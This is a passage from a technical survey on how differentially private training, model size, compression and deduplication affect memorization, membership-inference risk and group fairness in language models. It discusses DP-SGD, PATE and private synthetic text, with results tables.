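| Both | No consistent trend | Rose | Fell, with smaller differences between groups |

Smaller models thus did better on the tone of completions and worse on classification, while whether they showed less gender bias depended on the training text. The worst classification problems persisted at every size, with unusually high false positive rates for sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual". Ali and colleagues attribute such outliers mainly to the fine-tuning data.

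The largest of these models is still small by current standards, and each combination of size and data had only one pretraining run. The smallest GPT-2 also had a lower stereotype score than the largest, but its weaker language ability may explain that.

### More noise in larger models

In DP-SGD, clipping limits each text's gradient to length C whatever the model's size, but the total amount of noise grows with the model. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that the noise added to p parameters has a total length of about Cσ√p. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000 texts, the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000, while the noise has a length of about 11,000 in a model with 125 million parameters and 39,000 in one with 1.5 billion.

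Larger pretrained models did better with private training, although many researchers had expected them to suffer most. At ε = 3, RoBERTa-large reached 85.5% on the inference test MNLI, and the smaller RoBERTa-base reached 82.5%. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) found the same pattern in four sizes of GPT-2 trained to describe tables of data in words. At ε = 6.8, their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written descriptions, rose from 38.5 for the smallest model to 43.8 for the largest. The non-private baseline was 48.1.

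Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the length of the noise matters little in itself. Low-rank adaptation trains only about 0.15 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2 instead of all 125 million, which makes the noise 29 times shorter for the same C and σ. At ε = 8, low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning both had a BLEU score of about 63 on restaurant descriptions, while training the same network privately from scratch gave 24. Pretraining raised the score because it left the model much less to learn from the private data.

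A model that performs better after private training doesn't necessarily lose less performance from it. The table shows perplexities from a dialogue task. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of private perplexity at ε = 3 to non-private perplexity, which equals the increase in loss per token.

| Model | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | Increase in loss at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 0.28 |
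| GPT-2 medium | 15.4 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 0.29 |
| DialoGPT medium | 14.3 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0.21 |

Private training reduced the performance of the two GPT-2 models by almost the same amount, although one is nearly three times the size of the other. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* concludes that larger models also keep more of their accuracy under DP, but the results on this task give that claim little support. Relevant pretraining limited the drop more than extra size did. DialoGPT medium is the size of GPT-2 medium but had already learned from online conversations, and its performance dropped about a quarter less.

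The same may be true of groups of users. Pretraining on web text would prepare a model better for people whose way of writing is common on the web, as with DialoGPT, than for people whose dialect is rare there, as with GPT-2. A larger model has probably picked up more of the rare dialect, but a small model pretrained on suitable text might do as well.

### Why the extra noise does little harm

The noise has standard deviation Cσ in any single direction, regardless of how many parameters the model has. Extra parameters add noise in extra directions, which does harm only if the model's predictions are sensitive to those directions.

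Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, found that the gradients in language model fine-tuning lie mostly in a few directions. They also proved a result about such cases. Let G_k be the greatest length a gradient can have outside the k most important directions, and suppose that G_k ≤ G₀ · k^(−c) for some c above 1/2. Then the extra loss from private training is at most proportional to

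(√log(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c))

where n is the number of training examples. The number of parameters doesn't appear. Under the older worst-case bound, which grows with √p, going from 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters would raise the possible loss about 3.5 times. The proof assumes a convex loss, so for language models it is only a possible explanation.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same observation by projecting the gradients onto a few dominant directions and adding noise only in those directions. This could hurt small groups, because common text may determine which directions dominate. In the earlier example of 90 common and 10 rare texts, keeping only the strongest direction after clipping would remove the rare group's signal completely.

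### The best size for private pretraining

Size helps much less when all of pretraining is private, because the model then has to learn everything from noisy updates. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained BERT models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computation (about 6 × parameters × tokens processed).

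For a training budget of 10²² operations, the best model size is about 10 billion parameters without DP but only about 100 million with it. The larger model would process about 17 tokens per parameter and the smaller one about 170,000. Using a smaller model leaves more computation for larger batches and more steps. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, and VaultGemma's was about 53,000.

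Extra computation eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more data or a looser privacy budget. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stops falling noticeably at about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model has 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues say a developer could train a 1-billion-parameter model optimally with text from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations. They ran all the experiments with batches of 1,024 texts and calculated the effect of larger batches. They left fine-tuning to future work.

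The best model size under the scaling laws is the one with the lowest average loss, which depends mostly on common text. A rare group might do better with a larger model that is slightly worse on average. A developer who follows the scaling laws could therefore expose that group to both the storage limits of a small model and the effects of clipping and noise.

Larger batches reduce the effect of noise on rare groups but not the effect of clipping. In the example of common and rare texts, a batch 100 times as large with the same σ would raise the rare group's pull from 2 times the noise to 200 times. (At a fixed ε, σ would have to rise somewhat.) But the step would still turn only 6 degrees toward the rare group instead of 24. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) also notes that noise becomes small relative to the signal in large-scale private pretraining,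 so clipping determines how training settings should change with size. Its rules cover a model's width but not its depth, because noise accumulates from layer to layer.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Many small models are compressed versions of larger ones. Pruning removes parameters, quantization stores them with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker et al., 2020) reported that pruning image classifiers hardly changed their overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed performance on underrepresented features.

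Results for language models are mixed and mostly concern stereotypes and toxicity. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxicity. In earlier studies that it reviews, distillation reduced bias but made models less effective, and structured pruning, which removes whole components, also tended to reduce bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models*, which used 13 benchmarks, reports that quantization can strengthen or weaken bias in unexpected ways. Compressing a privately trained model without reusing the private data preserves its privacy guarantee but may change its fairness results.

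Distillation can also reduce memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. In the Pythia family, the teacher had 12 billion parameters and the small models had 1.4 billion. The table gives the share of passages that each model completed exactly.

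| Family | Small model, distilled | Small model, ordinary training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |

The distilled models also predicted new text better than the ordinary small ones. In the Pythia family, the teacher memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model did not, and the student memorized only 18 of them. Students trained on text the teacher had written, instead of on its probabilities, memorized 2.7 times as many such passages. An earlier machine translation study, which also used the teacher's output text, found that students usually inherit what their teachers memorized.

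The teacher and the ordinary small model had both memorized about 96% of the passages that the Pythia student memorized. These were mostly predictable, easily compressed texts. Memorizing fewer unusual passages is good for privacy, but a student might also learn less about unusual ways of writing. Borkar and colleagues report average loss, which could improve even if this happened. Distillation on private text also provides no formal privacy guarantee. A developer could get one by training the teacher with DP and then distilling it using only public text.

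### Varying size at a fixed privacy budget

A limited search of the literature found no study that varies model size at a fixed ε and measures bias. Srivastava and colleagues tested models of 82 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but with different text collections and bias tests. Matzken and colleagues used a single size, and Tenorio and colleagues had only one privately pretrained model to test. McKenna and colleagues systematically varied both size and noise but didn't measure bias.

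A suitable experiment could fine-tune existing models as follows:

- **Sizes:** four models of about 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. The Pythia family includes these sizes.
- **Privacy budgets:** ε = 2 and ε = 8, plus training without DP and training with clipping alone. If the batch size, number of steps and δ are the same, every size needs the same σ, because privacy accounting doesn't depend on the number of parameters.
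- **Data:** messages labeled by the writer's dialect, with one dialect making up a few percent of the total.
- **Settings:** a separate search for the best learning rate at each size, with the same number of trials.
- **Metrics:** next-token loss for each dialect, stereotype preferences item by item, and bias in generated text, including comparisons with ordinary models of equal loss.
- **Seeds:** five for each combination, making 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 final runs.

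Small size makes the conflict worse for performance disparities if the disparate impact of DP is greater in smaller models. Suppose DP raises the smallest model's loss by 0.50 for the rare dialect and 0.30 for the common one, and the largest model's by 0.25 and 0.20. The disparate impact is then 0.20 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one, so small size has made the conflict worse. If it were 0.20 at both sizes, a larger model would predict better for everyone without reducing the unfairness that DP adds.

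Stereotyping would be harder to measure precisely. If the effect of DP on StereoSet, estimated from one pair of private and ordinary models, has a standard error of about 1 point, the difference between the effects at two sizes has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Five seeds would reduce this to about 0.6 if the errors were independent, but they are not fully so because every run uses the same test items. The experiment could therefore detect only differences of about 2 points or more.

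Fine-tuning can't show whether size affects how stereotypes form under DP, because the models would already have stereotypes from pretraining. A second series of models, trained privately from scratch at 10 to 300 million parameters, could test for this effect. It would also include models as small as those in phone keyboards.

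## Whether deduplication carries the same cost

DP-SGD reduces accuracy for rare groups because it clips each text's gradient and adds noise. Deduplication does neither, and it leaves texts that occur only once unchanged. But removing copies changes the proportions of the data, which could make a model more or less stereotyped. Deduplication also does little to protect the privacy of people whose texts occur only once.

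### How deduplication finds copies

The simplest kind of copy is a passage that occurs word for word in several documents. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Their exact method works as follows:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
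2. Sort every position in the sequence alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana".
3. Scan the sorted list, in which copies are now neighbors, for neighboring entries that share at least their first 50 tokens.
4. Delete the shared passage from one of the two documents.

This misses near-copies, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. The usual method for those is MinHash:

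1. Represent each document by the set of all its runs of five tokens.
2. Define the similarity s of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either.
3. Turn each set into a short signature of hashed values, because comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, two documents become a possible match with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. That is 99.5% for s = 0.8, 30% for s = 0.7 and 0.04% for s = 0.5.
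4. Compare the possible matches token by token and confirm those with an edit similarity above 0.8.
5. Group the matching documents and keep one from each group.

In C4, the largest group had 250,933 documents. The exact method marked 7.2% of C4's tokens as copies and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. MinHash marked 3.0% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% of those in RealNews.

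Both methods are still in use. *FOLD* (2026) calls near-duplicate removal the dominant technique for cleaning text collections. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model whose developers applied both methods to its training data.

Meaning-based deduplication goes further and removes items that express nearly the same content in different forms. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, SemDeDup, which other researchers developed for captioned images. A pretrained model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content have embeddings that are close together. SemDeDup sorts the embeddings into clusters and treats any two images in a cluster as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold. It keeps only the image farthest from the cluster's center in each set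 of duplicates. Researchers have proposed the same procedure for text.

### How much copying it prevents

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each of its two deduplicated versions. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of tokens in these texts that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

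| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact copies removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass over the training data, deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 or more without worsening perplexity. After two passes, removing near-copies reduced it by a factor of only about six. A second pass repeats every text, which partly undoes the removal of copies.

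In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that their models generated a sequence that occurred 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also compared two of the C4 models from the earlier study. In a million samples, the model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the one trained without exact copies produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

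More recent work has shown that these methods leave much repetition behind. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models, and used membership inference to measure how well the models memorized the originals. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced strengthened memorization 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy did. A copy with half its tokens replaced still strengthened it 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

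Both of the usual methods can miss such near-copies. Suppose two 100-token notices differ in four evenly spaced tokens. They share 76 of 116 five-token runs, a similarity of 0.66, so MinHash with the settings above has only about a 9% chance of catching them. The exact method also misses them, because they share no passage as long as 50 tokens.

Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training dataset that its makers had already deduplicated by document. On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies also had 3,000 near-copies that differed by at most 10 tokens. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy, removing only the exact copies would leave the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies.

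They also found that memorization depends mostly on shared wording. Near-copies made by replacing tokens with ones that preserved the meaning increased memorization only slightly more than those made with random replacements, and paraphrases contributed mainly through the words they shared with the original. Meaning-based deduplication therefore probably adds little privacy beyond thorough removal of near-copies, though it can still save training time.

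Repetition contributes to the memorization of private text as well as web pages. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six kinds of text. In a single pass, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized 4.6% of sequences from a collection of company emails and 4.1% from chatbot conversations, but only 0.015% from general web text. For the chatbot conversations, a classifier using little more than how often each sequence occurred and how far it could be compressed predicted very well which ones a model would memorize. Borkar and colleagues conclude that duplicated and templated text drives much of the memorization in emails and chats.

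### How removing copies shifts the balance

Removing copies can help a rare group if most of the copies are of common text. In the earlier example of 90 common and 10 rare texts, suppose that 30 of the common texts are copies. After they are removed, an ordinary training step turns 34 degrees toward the rare group instead of 24. But if 8 of the 10 rare texts are copies and none of the common ones are, removing the copies reduces the turn to 5 degrees, about the same as with clipping. This could happen to a community whose writing appears on the web mainly as reposted song lyrics, prayers or official notices.

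Deduplication can also weaken or strengthen stereotypes. The table gives two invented cases. In the first, 30 different texts refer to a nurse as "she", and each occurs three times, for a total of 90. Another 10 texts, all different, refer to a nurse as "he". In the second, 1,000 job advertisements contain the same 60-token paragraph welcoming women engineers. Another 500 texts, all different, describe engineers, 400 of them male and 100 female.

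| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses: female / male mentions | 90 / 10 | 30 / 10 |
| Share that fits the stereotype | 90% | 75% |
| Engineers: female / male mentions | 1,100 / 400 | 101 / 400 |
| Share that fits the stereotype | 27% | 80% |

The result for engineers depends on the method. The exact method deletes the paragraph from all but one advertisement. MinHash compares whole documents, so it keeps every copy of the paragraph if the rest of each advertisement differs. Both methods would keep a 20-token welcome.

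Counts like these do influence what a model prefers. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared word associations in the training data of two 1-billion-parameter models with the models' choices on StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. The more strongly the data favored the stereotyped wording of an item, the more strongly the models tended to prefer it. The relationship appeared within the first 2,000 steps of training and persisted.

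Deduplication is still likely to have a smaller effect than the invented counts suggest. A thousand copies of one paragraph teach a model to recite that paragraph, but they probably affect its general associations with engineers less than a thousand different texts would. Much of the removed text also has nothing to do with social groups. Lee and colleagues found that many of the near-copies in C4 and Wikipedia were computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as places, businesses and dates. They also warn that removing repeated passages could delete the attribution for a statement but leave the statement, because attributions often recur across documents.

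They also point out that removing copies corrects only the over-representation of some texts. It does not add text by people who are missing from the data because they write in other languages or mostly outside the public web.

### Pythia with and without duplicates

The Pythia models are well suited to testing how deduplication affects bias. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained them in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile and again on a copy reduced to 207 billion tokens by removing near-duplicates with MinHash. All the models processed about 300 billion tokens, so those trained on the deduplicated copy went through it about one and a half times. The comparison is therefore between training on some text many times and training on all text once or twice. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit of deduplication for language ability, so lost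 ability is less of a concern here than with DP.

In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these pairs of models on gender bias. They used sentences that work equally well with "he" or "she" and contain no words strongly associated with either, such as "We appreciate that she's here". A model counts as neutral on a sentence if it gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other, and its score is the percentage of sentences on which it is neutral. Three of the five test sets contain generated sentences of up to 5, 10 or 20 words, and the other two are filtered versions of WinoBias and the similar Winogender.

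The table gives the deduplicated model's score minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the deduplicated model was neutral more often.

| Model size | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 160 million | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| 410 million | −17.1 | 0.4 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
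| 1.4 billion | −5.5 | −4.8 | −6.8 | −3.7 | −18.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 6.9 billion | 6.5 | 0.3 | 7.9 | −3.9 | 9.4 |
| 12 billion | −11.7 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | 1.9 |

Belem and colleagues see no consistent trend. Deduplication lowered the score in 21 of the 35 comparisons and raised it in 14. The average change was slightly negative on every test set, but on the five-word sentences, for example, the drop of 2.5 points was smaller than its standard error of about 3.5.

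Some of the largest differences look like chance. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score fell by 17 points on sentences of up to 5 words but didn't fall on those of up to 10. The filtered Winogender set has only 107 sentence pairs, so the drop of 18.7 points represents 20 pairs. Deduplication also didn't consistently push the models toward one gender. At 12 billion parameters, it strengthened a preference for "she" on the sentences of up to 5 words and for "he" on WinoBias.

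Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its bias score. Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Two single models would therefore have to differ by about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs, or 2.4 on StereoSet, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Scores in individual categories varied much more, with the highest and lowest of the ten 19 points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance.

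Belem and colleagues also use sentences that avoid the words that carry stereotypes, so their scores don't measure stereotyping and can't show whether deduplication weakens the link between nurses and women. A limited search found no published StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs scores for both sets of Pythia models. All the models are public, so running those tests would take little compute.

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models trained on different data recipes, but they don't describe any comparison as a test of deduplication. Across five mixtures of two text collections, the StereoSet score stayed between 61.0 and 63.5. If changing the source of the text affects the overall score so little, removing copies from one source may well affect it less.

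### What FairDeDup found in image models

The clearest evidence that deduplication can affect fairness comes from models that match images with captions. Slyman and colleagues trained one such model on about 375 million image-caption pairs from the web and another on the half that remained after deduplication with SemDeDup. Deduplication lowered performance on standard tests by less than one percentage point, but its effects on fairness were mixed.

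They measured fairness in two ways. For recall, they asked the models to recognize people's occupations and other roles in photographs, and compared how often the models were right for each group. For skew, they searched for images with captions such as "a photo of a smart person" and compared each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of all the photographs. A score of zero is ideal on both measures.

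| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gap by gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Recall gap by gender, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Recall gap by skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Recall gap by skin tone, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Recall gap, middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Skew toward the favored gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
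| Skew toward the favored race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |

SemDeDup made every gender measure worse, while some measures for skin tone, race and age improved and others got worse. In a smaller test on labeled photographs, it also removed slightly more images of minorities than of others. For example, the share of people who did not appear masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9%.

FairDeDup changes only which duplicate the program keeps. The developer lists groups that should be represented, such as older women with dark skin, and the pretrained model converts a description of each group into an embedding. As the program works through a cluster, it tracks how closely the images it has kept match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented group. It does this separately in each cluster, so extra pictures of female nurses can't make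 up for missing pictures of female doctors.

The fix improved on SemDeDup on most measures, but the average recall gap between middle-aged and younger people grew. Slyman and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't balance male and female dancers if it puts them in separate clusters, and that any bias in the pretrained model affects which images the program keeps.

Shorter training may have caused part of the original problem. All the models made 16 passes through their data, so those trained on half the images took half as many steps. A model trained on a random half of the images would have shown how much of the change came from deduplication itself.

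Only some of this applies to text. FairDeDup's choice of which copy to keep makes no difference when the copies are exact. The choice can matter for near-copies, such as two versions of a job description that differ only in "he" and "she". A simple equivalent of FairDeDup would keep the version whose pronoun is rarer in similar texts. Deduplication also conflicts with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies that differ from the originals in only a few words. MinHash would delete many of these copies, so a developer who uses both methods should deduplicate before augmenting.

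Meaning-based deduplication poses a greater risk for text. An embedding model trained on little text in a dialect might place texts in that dialect close together even when their topics differ, and so mark too many of them as duplicates. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Text that occurs only once

Deduplication protects people whose text appears more than once on the web. Text that appears only once has no copies to remove. Models seldom reproduce such text word for word, but an attacker may still be able to tell that it was in the training data.

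Kandpal and colleagues report that their attacks, averaged across all thresholds, were close to chance on sequences that occurred only once in the training data. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sequences outside the training data, the strongest attack, which compares the model's loss with that of a second model, identified 10% of the sequences that occurred once. Differential privacy with ε = 2 would limit any attack with that false positive rate to identifying about 0.7% of texts chosen in advance.

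Deduplication also hardly weakened this attack. Its AUC was 0.88 for the model trained on the original C4 and 0.87 for the model trained on the deduplicated version. The AUCs of two simpler attacks fell from 0.76 and 0.86 to about 0.68. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books with planted passages and found an AUC of 0.59 for passages that occurred once and 0.90 for those that occurred 10 times.

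Good models retain some text that occurs only once because doing so can improve accuracy. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, describes data with a long tail, where many rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share. From one example of a rare kind, a learner can't distinguish a meaningless oddity from the only sample of something that will come up again. If the tail is long enough, ignoring such examples lowers accuracy.

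Suppose that 20,000 rare ways of writing each account for one text in 100,000, so that together they make up 20% of all text. In a random training set of 100,000 texts, about 37% of these ways of writing don't occur at all, 37% occur exactly once, and 26% occur more often. A model that learns nothing from single examples will do badly on those that occur once, which make up 7.4% of all future text, while a model that memorizes the examples can do better. Not memorizing probably hurts performance less on a real dialect, because it overlaps with the majority dialect.

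### Unequal exposure and a common bound

If models memorize rare examples more than common ones, people who write in unusual ways may be easier to detect in the training data. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, found statistically significant differences between groups in how often such attacks succeed. They also warn that simply running existing attacks on each group can exaggerate the differences.

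Deleting a person's data after training may not solve the problem. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of chosen texts from a trained language model. They planted records with rare personal details to stand in for minorities. After unlearning, these records leaked at least 20% more than ordinary ones, so a test on randomly chosen records would have overstated how well the methods protect minorities.

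These findings support an argument that differential privacy can improve fairness. It limits every record's exposure by the same bound, however unusual the record is. Suppose an attack with a false positive rate of 1% identifies 2% of the majority's texts and 20% of a minority's. Private training with ε = 2 would cap both figures at about 7.4%. Deduplication would not change the gap if none of the texts had copies. Kulynych and colleagues show that differential privacy bounds the difference in vulnerability between groups, though they add that it can greatly reduce accuracy.

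That loss of accuracy is the main objection, because much of it can fall on the people the bound protects most. In the long-tail example, a model trained with a strict privacy budget would learn almost nothing from ways of writing that occur once or a few times, so it could do badly on nearly the whole 20%. A patient whose letters reveal a diagnosis may accept worse predictions in exchange for privacy, but someone who writes a minority dialect in public posts may have little to hide and prefer a keyboard that predicts their words accurately.

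The shared bound also protects people less equally than it seems to, because it usually applies to each record rather than each person. People get weaker protection if they have many texts in the data or if their texts have many copies. Kandpal and colleagues therefore recommend deduplication even for private training. Near-copies that MinHash misses would still weaken protection for anyone whose words others have reposted with small changes.

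## How developers can balance the two goals

A developer who wants a model to be both private and fair makes most of the important choices before training starts, beginning with whether to use private text at all. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, lists several substitutes, including public collections such as the Enron emails, text by hired writers, and text from a general language model prompted to imitate private text. None of these exposes the users, but it is hard to make them resemble what users write, or even to check whether they do.

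Developers can first train a model on a substitute for users' private data and use it as a baseline. They can test it on texts that some users have agreed to share, and report the results separately for each group. A model privately tuned on user data has to perform better than this baseline for every group, because otherwise some people take on a privacy risk without getting a better model.

### What one record is, and which ε

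Developers next choose what counts as one record. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that a record include at least all of one user's data whenever possible. Someone who talks to a banking assistant may mention the same account number in many conversations, and a guarantee that covers each conversation separately may not stop the model from learning that number.

Emails and chats are harder to handle because one text can concern several people. If each email counts only as its sender's data, a person's secret may be unprotected when it also appears in emails they received. A stricter rule assigns each email to everyone who sent or received it and limits each person to k emails. This limit also affects fairness, because it makes the model depend less on the people with the most emails. With k = 10, someone with 1,000 emails loses at least 990 of them, while someone with eight may lose none.

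User records never match people perfectly. A person with two accounts, each protected at ε = 1, has an effective ε of 2. If five relatives write about one relative's illness, the bound for that fact is five times the bound for one user. Reported values of ε also may not be comparable, because some guarantees cover adding or removing a record and others cover replacing one. A replacement guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε.

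Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers to consider how sensitive the text is and how likely an attack is when choosing ε. Fairness is a reason to compare several values, since a larger ε, which weakens privacy, may help some groups much more than others. But these comparisons, like any tuning, also weaken the overall privacy guarantee.

### DP-SGD, PATE or synthetic text

DP-SGD is not the only way to train on private text. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) works as follows:

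1. Split the private data into separate parts and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each.
2. Show the teachers a public, unlabeled example and count their votes for each possible label.
3. Add noise to the counts and keep the label with the most votes.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

Each private record affects one teacher and therefore at most one vote per example, so moderate noise can hide its effect. Developers train the teachers without adding noise.

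*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. At the same ε, PATE was roughly twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s. This advantage didn't carry over to the harder task of recognizing digits in photographs of house numbers, where the 8 had half as many images as the other digits and both methods scored below 5% on it.

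A small group suffers under PATE too, because splitting the data leaves each teacher with too few of the group's examples. With 50 teachers, each saw about ten images of the rare digit. With 250, each saw two, and accuracy on that digit fell almost to zero. Ten teachers gave the best results, but having fewer teachers makes each vote harder to hide.

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), a different paper with the same main title, compared the two methods for image generation. The disparities were again smaller with PATE, but stricter privacy made the common classes even more common in PATE's output, while it evened out the classes in DP-SGD's.

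PATE is a poor fit for language models that generate text because it needs a vote for every token, rather than one per example as in classification. Privacy loss grows with these votes, and *SynBench* (2025) describes this as impractical for large-scale synthesis. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that related methods turn about 1,000 private examples into only 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. PATE also needs public examples from every group. Uniyal and colleagues point out that it can't be used for medical notes if no such notes are public.

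Training on private synthetic text is more practical. The developer fine-tunes a large language model with DP-SGD, uses it to generate new texts, and trains the small model on them in the ordinary way. Training the small model requires no further noise, because further computation on a differentially private output doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. People can also read, label and rebalance the synthetic text, which they usually can't do with the originals. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) benchmarks such fairness fixes for classifiers trained on private synthetic tables.

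However, the generator is still trained with DP-SGD, which can put rare groups at a disadvantage. In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) tested this by training classifiers to predict diagnosis codes from real or synthetic versions of the intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III, then evaluating them on real notes. The gap in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's rate of missed diagnoses and the overall rate.

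| Training notes | F1 score | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Most of the increase in the race gap came with DP, while the gender gap hardly changed. The experiment shows that synthetic text doesn't avoid the problem, but not whether it is fairer than training a classifier on the real notes with DP-SGD, which the experiment didn't test.

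Rebalancing also has limits. A developer can generate more notes about a minority, but if the generator learned little about that minority, the extra notes will mostly repeat the same mistakes.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a privately fine-tuned generator when developers have more than about 10,000 private texts. They prefer private evolution when there are fewer than about 5,000, or when ε is below 1. This method leaves the language model unchanged and selects the best of its outputs using noisy votes based on the private texts. It works badly for kinds of text that are missing from the model's pretraining data, which could include a dialect that is rare on the web.

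### Swapped copies without a weaker guarantee

Srivastava and colleagues lowered gender bias in their private models with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped to the training data. But a sentence and its swapped copy come from the same person and contain nearly the same information. If DP-SGD treats them as two records, the stated ε understates the privacy risk.

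Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, give the general rule for pure differential privacy. If datasets D and D′ differ in d records, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(εd) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 3 per record, the bound for a pair of records is ε = 6. The pair's presence can then make an outcome up to about 403 times as likely, compared with about 20 times for a single record. When δ is above zero, applying the definition twice also raises δ to (1 + e^ε)δ, or about 21 times its original value.

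The solution is to make the pair one record. Whenever DP-SGD draws a sentence s, it should compute the gradients of both s and its copy s′, average them, and only then clip:

ḡ = clip( [g(s) + g(s′)] / 2, C )

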